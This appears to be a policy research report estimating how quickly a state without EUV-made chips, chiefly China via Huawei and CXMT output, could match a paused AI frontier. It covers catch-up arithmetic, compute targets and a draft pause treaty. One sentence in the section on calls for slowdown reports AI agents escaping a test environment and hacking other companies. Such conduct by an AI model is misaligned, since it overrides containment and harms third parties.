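# How long a state without EUV-made chips would need to match a paused AI frontier

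## What changes when the frontier stops moving

Frontier models are the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, and the frontier is their level of capability. It moves because a few companies, most of them American, keep training stronger models. Researchers and campaigners have proposed that governments should be able to halt that training for a while, to give safety work and regulation time to catch up. A common objection is that a state that stayed out of such an agreement would keep training, reach the frontier and perhaps pass it. The strength of this objection depends on how long that state would take to reach the frontier.

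Suppose the states that control the supply of advanced AI chips (the coalition) pause AI training together, while a state outside the coalition (the holdout) continues. The frontier then stays fixed, and the catch-up time is how long the holdout takes, from the start of the pause, to build a model that matches it. China is the case to examine because it is the only country besides the United States with a large AI industry. It would also have to make its chips without the best chipmaking machines.

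### Compute, chips and the machines behind them

A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers a little at each step. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats training compute as a key determinant of what a model can do. It reports that the computing power behind top models grew 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years, which works out to about 4.5-fold a year.

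Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). One Nvidia H100, an AI chip that began shipping in 2022, would need more than 670 years to do that much arithmetic at its full rated speed for 16-bit precision, and chips in real training runs reach only part of that speed. Developers therefore link tens of thousands of chips together. To add up the computing power of different chips, analysts measure it in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the rated speed of one H100.

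An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply data fast enough to keep it from being idle. A holdout would have trouble getting either part.

Chipmakers use light to print the circuits of a logic die, a process called lithography, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest features. US export controls restrict sales of advanced lithography machines to China, and Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to make its own until after 2030. Chinese factories rely on the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) method. They can print finer patterns with DUV by printing a single layer in several passes, but the extra passes slow production and raise the cost and the risk of defects.

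HBM is scarce for a different reason. Manufacturers make it by stacking memory dies, which is difficult to do in volume, and Nvidia's suppliers are the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before export controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, with China's own memory makers only beginning to produce in quantity. The HBM shortage currently limits how many chips China can finish, whereas the lack of EUV machines mostly reduces the amount of arithmetic each chip can do.

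### Calls for a slower frontier

Calls for slower development multiplied in 2026, and the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the main example. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September, Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down. The letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They do not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and one signatory from Google thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. A week before the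 letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

One company's halt falls far short of an agreement among states, and no coalition pause exists. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers were still struggling to find consensus in mid-September. Any catch-up date therefore gives the time a holdout would need if a pause began, and does not predict that one will.

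### A moving target and a fixed one

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models.

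A little algebra captures the difference that a pause would make. Let the level of a model be the training compute that a developer would need to build it with the methods known at the start. On this scale a better method counts as progress in the same way as a larger stock of chips. Let F0 be the frontier's level at the start and C0 the holdout's. The frontier's level grows by a factor g each year and the holdout's by a factor h. After t years the frontier stands at F0·g^t and the holdout at C0·h^t, so the ratio between them is

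(F0/C0) · (g/h)^t.

This ratio stays constant if h equals g and grows without limit if h is below g. In either case, the holdout never catches up, even if it improves enormously. It catches up only if h exceeds g, and doing so takes ln(F0/C0)/ln(h/g) years.

Freezing the frontier sets g to 1. The target stays at F0, and the holdout reaches it when C0·h^t = F0, that is, after

t = ln(F0/C0) / ln(h) years.

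Any growth at all (h above 1) is now enough to get there eventually. Take a frontier at level 100 and a holdout at level 10, with invented growth rates of fourfold a year for the frontier and threefold for the holdout:

| Years from the start | Frontier, still moving | Frontier, frozen | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 30 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 100 | 90 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 100 | 270 |

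The holdout starts with a tenfold gap. If the frontier keeps moving, the gap widens every year and reaches almost 24-fold after three years. The holdout matches a frozen frontier after ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1 years, even though its own performance is the same in both cases.

A frontier that slows without stopping is an intermediate case, and it is relevant because the July letter is about pacing rather than halting. If the leaders in the example cut their growth from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year, the holdout gains on them by a factor of two each year and draws level after about 3.3 years.

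Because catch-up time depends on the logarithm of the starting gap, a large error in estimating the gap can matter less than a modest error in estimating the holdout's growth. If the holdout grows threefold a year against a frozen frontier, closing a 100-fold gap takes 4.2 years, only twice as long as closing a tenfold gap. If it grows only 1.5-fold a year, closing the tenfold gap takes 5.7 years. The growth rate is also harder to know than the gap, because it combines the growth of the holdout's chip stock with the improvement of its methods, and either can change from year to year.

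### Months or years

Observers usually express China's distance from the frontier as a lag in time. Epoch AI calculates the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model's score on a capability index and finding how long ago the leading American model was last at or below that score. The lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

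A lag of this kind converts directly into a catch-up time. If the holdout is L years behind, it stands today where the frontier stood L years ago, which means that F0/C0 = g^L. Putting this into the formula for the frozen frontier gives

t = L · ln(g) / ln(h).

If the holdout kept its old pace, and that pace had matched the leader's, then h equals g and the catch-up time is L. A state seven months behind would match the paused frontier seven months after the pause began. On this reasoning, even a one-year pause would erase the coalition's lead.

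Hardware comparisons suggest a much slower catch-up. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American labs have 10 to 100 times more computing resources than Chinese ones. A holdout that doubled its computing resources every year, with no other source of progress, would need 3.3 to 6.6 years to close a gap of that size. Chip production figures also suggest a slow catch-up. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 880,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, against Nvidia's 23 million. Even in Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei's production in 2030 is below Nvidia's 2026 figure.

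The two estimates are hard to reconcile. If the frontier's level grows 4.5-fold a year, as training compute has over the long run, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of only about 2.4-fold. Better methods also raise the frontier's level, so it probably grows faster than that. But even at 15-fold a year, the gap would be less than fivefold, while Lin's figure is ten- to a hundredfold. Chinese developers have evidently stayed much closer to the frontier than their hardware alone would suggest, and the catch-up time depends on how they did so and whether they could continue during a pause.

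The estimate in months may be too short because it assumes that the holdout would keep its old pace, which depended on outside support. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained logic dies from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and HBM from South Korea, both of which a coalition could try to cut off. Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of American models or reuse methods that American labs have already proved, a practice known as drafting. The essay *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress is tied to American progress, an American slowdown might slow both countries without any treaty. It presents this idea as speculation and offers little data for it. But if the idea is even partly right, the holdout's growth rate, h, would fall once the pause began, and catching up could take much longer. With g at 4.5 and a lag of seven months, a holdout that slowed to twofold growth a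 year would need about 15 months, and one that slowed to 1.3-fold growth would need more than three years.

The estimate in years has its own weaknesses. Nvidia's yearly output supplies customers worldwide, who use the chips for many purposes besides training, whereas the holdout has to match only the few models at the frozen frontier. It could concentrate its chips on a single training run and train for longer. It would also need less compute as time passed, because better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues raise this improvement as a problem for regulators, since it soon makes any fixed limit on training compute out of date.

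To estimate the catch-up time, an analyst must first identify the capability the holdout has to match and the compute used to train it. The analyst then counts the chips the holdout can make without EUV machines and works out how large a training run they allow. Next, the analyst lowers the compute target to account for better algorithms and adjusts the holdout's pace for what it can still copy from a leader that has stopped. Only after these steps can the analyst estimate when the holdout would catch up and how long a pause the coalition's lead would allow.

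## Choosing the fixed target

A pause fixes the frontier, but an analyst still has to choose what counts as matching it. It could mean training a model with as much compute as the largest run so far, running a research programme as big as a leading lab's, getting the same test scores, or serving a model of that standard to as many people. Some of these targets require more than ten times as many chips as others, so a catch-up date is hard to interpret unless the analyst says which one it refers to.

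### Four ways to match a frontier

The simplest target is the training compute of the largest single run behind a frontier model. With equally good methods and data, a holdout that completes a run of that size should get a model about as capable as the leader's. This is the target to use when asking how soon a holdout's best model could match the coalition's, and it is easy to compare with a chip count. It should include any reinforcement learning that shaped the finished model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer trains it towards the attempts that scored well.

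A leading lab uses far more compute than its largest training run needs, because it also tests new methods, trains trial versions and abandons runs that fail. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total capacity that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The totals cover research, training and inference (running finished models).

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
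|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The figure for OpenAI has the best support. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) derives it from the electrical power that OpenAI disclosed, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, using Nvidia's sales mix to convert power into chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar figure, 1.64 million H100e. The Anthropic figure is less reliable. It comes from a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main difficulty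 is estimating how much of the parent company's hardware goes to frontier AI rather than to uses such as recommending content.

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D) in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks that most of its R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Other labs show the same pattern. OpenAI's capacity, which rose from 386,000 H100e to 1.74 million during 2025, gives a rough estimate of the research target. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 H100e, and R&D had about 450,000 of them. Assuming these chips ran all year at a third of their rated 16-bit speed, they would have performed about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times the published estimate for the largest single run of that year.

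This larger target is the right one for estimating when a holdout could sustain its own frontier research programme and then pass the frontier with no leader to follow. It is probably too strict for merely matching the frontier, since a follower can skip many of the failed experiments.

A capability score, such as an average over many benchmark tests, is closest to what people usually mean by matching. Scoring a model doesn't require knowing how its developer trained it, and claims that China is some number of months behind are usually based on scores. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite Artificial Analysis to support their view that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Their paper contains a draft treaty from the Machine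 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities.

Scores have two drawbacks as a target. First, they may not reflect what a model can do. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists several problems with current evaluations, including that results carry over poorly to real work and that testers may not draw out all of a model's capabilities. Second, a score doesn't specify an amount of compute, and models with similar scores can differ hugely in how much they took to train. MIRI counts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, as near the frontier, although it took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released six months later. The two models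 were not equally capable, but if a good score is enough, a holdout may need only a small fraction of the leader's compute.

The capacity to serve a model widely is a different kind of target because it depends on how many chips the holdout can keep running. OpenAI, which serves around a billion users, used about 870,000 H100e for inference at the end of 2025 if inference still took half of its capacity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce almost exactly that much in the whole of 2026. A holdout could therefore finish training a frontier model but be able to run comparatively few copies of it. This target is useful for assessing when the holdout's economy or armed forces could use AI on a large scale, but it offers little reassurance about a single dangerous model.

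The single training run is the best starting point for estimating catch-up time. It corresponds to a definite event, the completion of one model, and an analyst can later adjust its compute to account for better methods. Capability scores are a useful check, because if a holdout reaches the same scores with much less compute, the estimate is too high.

### How much compute the largest runs use

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, about 24 times its estimate for GPT-4. No comparable public estimate appears to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026 (those with unreleased weights), so analysts can only extrapolate.

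Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the growth of frontier training runs at four- to fivefold a year, with the warning that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so January 2027 is a year and a half later. At fivefold growth, the largest run by then would use

5 × 10²⁶ × 5^1.5 ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

At fourfold growth it would use 4 × 10²⁷. Either way, the trend points to roughly 5 × 10²⁷ by early 2027 and 5 × 10²⁸ between spring and the end of 2028.

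The trend could easily fail. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5 six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. A lab can evidently advance the frontier without setting a record for training compute. If others have done the same since, the training compute of the best model of early 2027 could be well below 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

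A shortage of chips is unlikely to be the reason, at least for now. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about as fast in 2026. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 160,000 H100s a year at their full rated 16-bit speed. At the end of 2025, OpenAI already had the equivalent of more than ten times that many H100s. If it gave half of them to one run and they worked at a third of their rated speed, the run would take about seven months. The size of the largest run therefore depends mostly on how labs choose to divide their chips between training, experiments and users.

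The extrapolation to 2028 is weaker, because money and chip supply may start to limit growth. In Epoch's scenario, the two leading labs hold a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. They would hold about two-fifths after two and a half years and about four-fifths within five. Once they held most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling only if the industry more than doubled its capital spending every year. That spending was already approaching a trillion dollars a year in 2026. Epoch doubts that it could grow that fast unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

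### What a pause would freeze

The size of the target also depends on what the coalition agrees to stop. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a useful example because it sets numerical limits. It assumes that the United States and China lead the coalition together, so it does not cover China as a holdout, but its rules could apply to any group of states. It would also let members act against a non-member that tried to build superintelligence, starting with diplomacy and sanctions. A catch-up estimate, by contrast, assumes that nobody stops the holdout by force.

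The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. Post-training here means further training after a model's first large run, including all further training of models that exist when the treaty takes effect. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need inspectors' approval and may use only methods on an agreed list. Members must keep any chip cluster above 16 H100e in a declared, monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same figures, although the drafters describe them as best guesses that negotiators could change.

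MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it. It limits training compute instead, because a developer can calculate the FLOP in advance and inspectors can check it. MIRI sets the limit far below the frontier because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

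The holdout's target would be higher than that limit, because the draft lets people keep using models made before it takes effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The frozen frontier would be the best of these. If that were Grok 4, the holdout's target would be 500 times the treaty limit.

A less comprehensive pause might not freeze the frontier at all:

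| If the coalition stops only | Its labs could still | The frontier would |
|---|---|---|
| training runs above a threshold | improve their methods and train up to the threshold | stay still for years if the threshold is low, and keep moving if it is high |
| research on better algorithms | train larger models with known methods | keep moving as runs grow |
| chip production | train on existing chips with better methods | keep moving for some time |
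| public release | train and use new models privately | keep moving out of sight |

The height of a training threshold matters because methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If research continued at that rate, it would be between five and six years before a training run at their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could match Grok 4, a 2025 model that used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Until then, the old models would remain the best. If the coalition instead set the threshold at the frontier level of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, labs could train a better model every year without breaking the rule, and the frontier would advance at the full pace of research. In the catch-up formula, g would then be about 3, whereas a true freeze makes it 1.

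The draft closes this gap by also restricting four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, training spread across sites to escape monitoring, advances in making AI chips, and the design of faster or more efficient ones. Applied work in areas such as medicine and materials science stays legal if it does not advance general abilities. The draft also allows exemptions from the training limit for uses such as self-driving cars, so some specialised systems could keep improving. Policing research is much harder than counting chips, and Scher and colleagues accept that some progress may continue despite the ban.

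MIRI thinks a research halt might also let the coalition make some solid predictions of what a given amount of compute can do, if the halt really stopped progress in algorithms and data. Developers already have scaling laws, formulas that relate the compute in a training run to a statistical measure of the model's prediction errors, but these assume fixed algorithms and data. The coalition's predictions would not apply to a holdout that kept improving its methods.

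Halting chip production would not by itself hold the frontier in place, because the five labs already have enough chips for many training runs larger than Grok 4's. The median estimates of their holdings add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Scher and colleagues propose a halt only at factories that inspectors cannot monitor. Their draft treaty would let members keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked them, so the coalition's stock could grow during the pause, though the treaty's governing council could cap yearly output. The draft would bar nearly all sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members, so the holdout would have only the hardware it already had and whatever it could make itself.

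A ban on public release would do the least to hold the frontier in place. The best model outsiders could test would stay the same, but labs would keep training better ones for their own use. A holdout could match the last public model and still be as far behind the coalition as when the ban began.

### Models and abilities that outsiders cannot see

Some of this problem remains even if the coalition stops all training. Labs finish models before they release them, and the draft treaty protects any model created before it takes effect, released or not. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a model finished six months after the best public one would have used about 2.2 times as much compute. A holdout whose largest runs grow threefold a year would need almost nine extra months to match it.

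The target also depends on how much the frontier grows before the pause begins. MIRI imagines its treaty taking effect one to two years after it is proposed. If compute for the largest training run grows fivefold each year, the largest run by then would use 5 to 25 times as much compute. An analyst therefore has to estimate the frontier on the day training stops, including runs that finish just before the deadline.

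The coalition could also get more from its existing models. A model often does better with more inference compute, for instance when it can reason for longer or make several attempts at a problem. A lab that stopped training could use the freed chips for inference. If OpenAI moved all of its R&D compute to inference, it would roughly double the compute it has for running models, based on the even split between the two in 2025.

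The draft treaty only partly deals with this. Scher and colleagues want the research ban to cover better inference algorithms, but they exclude prompting (how users word their instructions to a model) from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models. They warn that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better on some critical test. Developers could also give an old model a modest amount of further training, as long as each run stayed within 10²³ FLOP.

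Extra inference raises the practical standard that a holdout has to meet, by an amount that is hard to estimate. MIRI points out that the effect of compute spent on post-training or inference is much less certain than the effect of compute spent on the first large run. The effect also depends on the task, since more attempts help a lot when a computer can check the answer, as in programming, and less when nobody can tell which attempt is best. The holdout can use extra inference too, and with enough spare chips it might match the frontier on some tasks using a model that took less compute to train. The side with more chips to run its models on benefits more from inference, and at the start of a pause that would be the coalition.

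### Three reference targets

Nobody outside the labs knows the size of the largest training run in 2026, and the evidence is too imprecise to support a single number. This report therefore uses three targets, each ten times the previous one, which cover most of the plausible range.

| Training compute | H100s needed for one year at full rated speed | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | The estimate for Grok 4, and a low estimate for a pause starting soon |
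| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 160,000 | The trend for early 2027, and roughly OpenAI's R&D compute for 2025 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.6 million | The trend for 2028, or a large allowance for hidden models and extra inference |

The H100 counts are based on the chip's 16-bit rating of 990 trillion operations a second. Real training runs need more chips or more time, although training in the less precise 8-bit format can recover some of the difference.

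The middle target is the best guess for a pause that began now. Extending the trend from Grok 4 to October 2026 gives about 3 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and allowing for an unreleased model could raise that to 5 × 10²⁷ or somewhat more. The lowest target would be right if labs had improved their models mainly through better methods, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5. The highest is more speculative because it requires either two more years of rapid growth before the pause or a very large gain from unreleased models and inference.

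The highest target may also suit a coalition that would accept a holdout reaching today's frontier. MIRI distinguishes between stopping all AI progress, which might appeal to someone worried about jobs, and preventing superintelligence, which is its own main aim. It hopes that the dangerous level is some way above the best existing models but does not know how far. A coalition with MIRI's aim needs to know when the holdout would reach that level, for which 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is only a proxy.

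Making the target ten times larger delays the catch-up date by 2.1 years for a holdout growing threefold a year and by 3.3 years for one growing twofold. The highest target is 100 times the lowest, so choosing it instead delays the date by 4.2 years in the faster case and 6.6 years in the slower one.

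## Estimating yearly chip output without EUV machines

The middle target would require at least 160,000 H100s running for a year, and once a pause began China would have to rely mainly on chips from its own factories. Even for 2025, outside estimates of Huawei's output range from about 200,000 to 805,000 AI chips. Forecasting later years requires finding the step in the production chain that limits total output.

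### From wafers to finished chips

A chip factory prints many copies of a logic die on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across, cuts the dies apart and throws away the faulty ones. A packaging plant mounts the good dies beside stacks of HBM, and some of the finished packages fail as well. Three lines of arithmetic give the yearly output:

chips the logic dies allow = 12 · W · d · y / k

chips the memory allows = M / m

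output in H100e = (the smaller of the two) · p · s

W is the number of wafers a month, d the number of dies that fit on a wafer, y the share of dies that work (the yield) and k the number of dies in a chip. M is the number of usable HBM stacks a year and m the number in each chip. The last line multiplies by p, the share of packages that work, and s, the speed of one chip in H100e.

Huawei's Ascend 950, its main AI chip of 2026, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each and about half the rated speed of an H100. A wafer has room for about 140 of these dies. If 35% of the dies work and 80% of the packages work, the packaging yield Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's earlier chips, each wafer gives about 20 finished chips. At 20,000 wafers a month, that is 4.8 million chips a year, or 2.4 million H100e.

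The memory supply allows far fewer chips. The 950DT, the version of the chip with fast memory, needs four HBM stacks, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese suppliers will provide enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 of these chips, or 120,000 H100e. In this example, the factories could make 20 times as many logic dies as there would be Chinese HBM for, so extra wafers would not increase output of the 950DT.

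### Why large dies fail more often

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, prints its best chips with immersion DUV machines, which shine light through a film of water to sharpen the image. The densest layers still need several passes, a technique called multipatterning, and each pass must line up almost perfectly with the one before. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) describes the loss of yield from multipatterning as dramatic.

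There is also a limit to how densely SMIC can pack transistors with multipatterning. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the process that TSMC will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser. Huawei will have to get most of its planned gains from larger dies or from more dies in each package.

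Larger dies are risky because defects land on a wafer more or less at random, and a larger die is more likely to catch one. If a wafer has D defects per unit of area, the share of dies of area A that escape them all is

y = e^(−D·A).

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those chips work, the formula gives about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The table also includes the formula's results for Huawei's AI chips.

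| Die | Area (mm²) | Share that work | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 | 70% | 320 |
| Ascend 950 (two per chip) | 400 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C (two per chip) | 665 | 18% | 14 |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 | 12% | 8 |

The 70% is an assumption, and SMIC's real yields could be better or worse. But the pattern probably explains why Huawei's 950 is slower than the 910C, its best chip of 2025, which has about 0.8 H100e of computing power. At the yields in the table, a wafer of 950 dies produces more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910C dies. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, but Huawei expects to rely much more on SMIC for the 950, so it had good reason to choose a die that SMIC could make in quantity.

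### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates 2026 chip output from the memory supply, matching each source of memory to the chip that can use it. The H100e figure in each row below follows from Epoch's unit counts and chip speeds.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably LPDDR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile and smuggling | 430,000 | 340,000 |
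| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI infers from the 950PR's low memory bandwidth, and from a purported photograph of the chip, that it uses memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. Huawei describes the memory as its own kind of HBM.

To estimate the stockpile, Epoch starts with about 13 million foreign HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each and assumes Huawei got 80% of them. It then deducts the memory in about 900,000 chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, allowing for failed packages. The remaining memory is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch adds another 150,000 because it thinks smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025, but it calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

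The total is therefore a poor measure of what China can make alone. About 43% of the computing power in the table depends on foreign HBM, and only about 14% uses Chinese HBM. The published uncertainty is for Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's, which is below 4% at the median and 6% at most. Six percent of Epoch's median estimate for Nvidia would be about 1.4 million H100e.

### From one million to more than ten million

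For later years, Epoch AI asks how much Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. Most of it would come from CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (ordinary computer memory, which manufacturers stack to make HBM). The model uses these figures, with wafer estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis:

| Year | CXMT wafers a month for HBM, at year's end | Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM |
|---|---|---|
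| 2025 | 5,000 | – |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 65% |

Epoch lowers Huawei's share over time because other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, also need memory. It adds a smaller supplier, XMC, which it assumes makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells it all to Huawei. It also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip, so most of a year's chips come from wafers started before CXMT reaches its year-end rate. Together, the lag and the use of year-end rates cut the estimate for Chinese HBM in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

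The estimate for Huawei's output in 2028 is just under 1 million H100e. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, that is about eight times the 2026 figure of 120,000. Huawei's total for 2026 is 880,000 H100e, but that includes chips with foreign HBM and LPDDR. The 2028 estimate is very uncertain. Even at the extremes of Epoch's intervals, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much as Huawei. With Epoch's median for Nvidia, that limit would still allow Huawei almost 5 million H100e.

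Epoch's figure for 2030 is much higher, at 12 to 18 million H100e. It comes from a rough scenario with optimistic assumptions about memory. The scenario assumes that by the end of 2030 China will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them, or 600,000, for HBM. Those 600,000 wafers are 18 times Epoch's figure for the end of 2026 and between five and six times its figure for the end of 2028.

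Much of the jump from 2028 to 2030 comes from faster chips. The Ascend 960, Huawei's main chip in the 2028 estimate, should be about as fast as one H100, so a million H100e means roughly a million chips. For 2030, Epoch assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, which is about as fast as four H100s. Output of 12 to 18 million H100e then means 3 to 4.5 million chips, three to four and a half times as many as in 2028. The number of chips grows less than the supply of memory wafers, partly because Epoch assumes that each 980 has a large amount of HBM (384 gigabytes).

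Several of these assumptions could fail. Huawei has not published the 980's specifications, so Epoch assumes that speed keeps doubling with each generation. Some forecasts that Epoch cites put China's DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month in 2030, which would reduce the scenario to about 8 to 13 million H100e. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, CXMT now has a capacity of about 300,000 wafers a month, and the plants it is building or planning could raise that past 600,000. Reaching 2 million would take much more construction than that.

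Logic dies could also become scarce. For the years until 2028, Epoch assumes that memory limits output, and says its figures would be upper bounds if logic or packaging ran short first. With the yields used above and SMIC's denser next process, a wafer would give about 12 H100e. Huawei alone would need 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month to make 12 to 18 million H100e a year. Better yields could roughly halve that number, but China's capacity for processing advanced wafers still matters much more in 2030 than in 2026.

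### A faster roadmap and slow memory

In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Wang Tao, announced that the Ascend 960DT would go on sale in the first quarter of 2027 instead of late that year. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the same date and puts the 960PR in the third quarter. The 970 is due in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, each with roughly double the computing power of the chip before it, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

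An earlier launch helps only if Huawei can make the chips in volume. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, says Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand. The Straits Times reports that Huawei also raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and blamed tight component supply. The earlier launch could raise output in 2027, when Huawei might put its scarce HBM into faster chips. It changes the later estimates less, because Epoch's 2028 figure already assumes the 960 and its 2030 scenario the 980.

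News about memory has been less encouraging for Huawei. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, from October 2026, cites people familiar with CXMT's plans who say that only 20% to 30% of its HBM3E works. The market leader, SK Hynix, gets about 70%. HBM3E is a recent, faster generation of HBM, but CXMT's performed more like the previous one in tests. CXMT nevertheless planned to begin limited production within two months.

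In November, Tom's Hardware found that no Chinese company could yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT aims to finish a packaging plant in Shanghai by the end of 2026, with a reported capacity of about 30,000 units a month. That would be enough for only 90,000 950DTs a year if a unit is one HBM stack, but if a unit is a wafer, the plant could handle all the HBM wafers SemiAnalysis expects from CXMT at that point. XMC has been building an HBM line since 2024, but nobody has confirmed that the line produces anything.

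This evidence makes Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 look optimistic. A one-year delay at CXMT would affect the later estimates more. If Huawei's output using Chinese HBM grows at a constant percentage rate between Epoch's figures for 2026 and 2028, it reaches about 350,000 H100e in 2027 and a million in 2028. A one-year delay would move those levels to 2028 and 2029.

### Other estimates of Huawei's output

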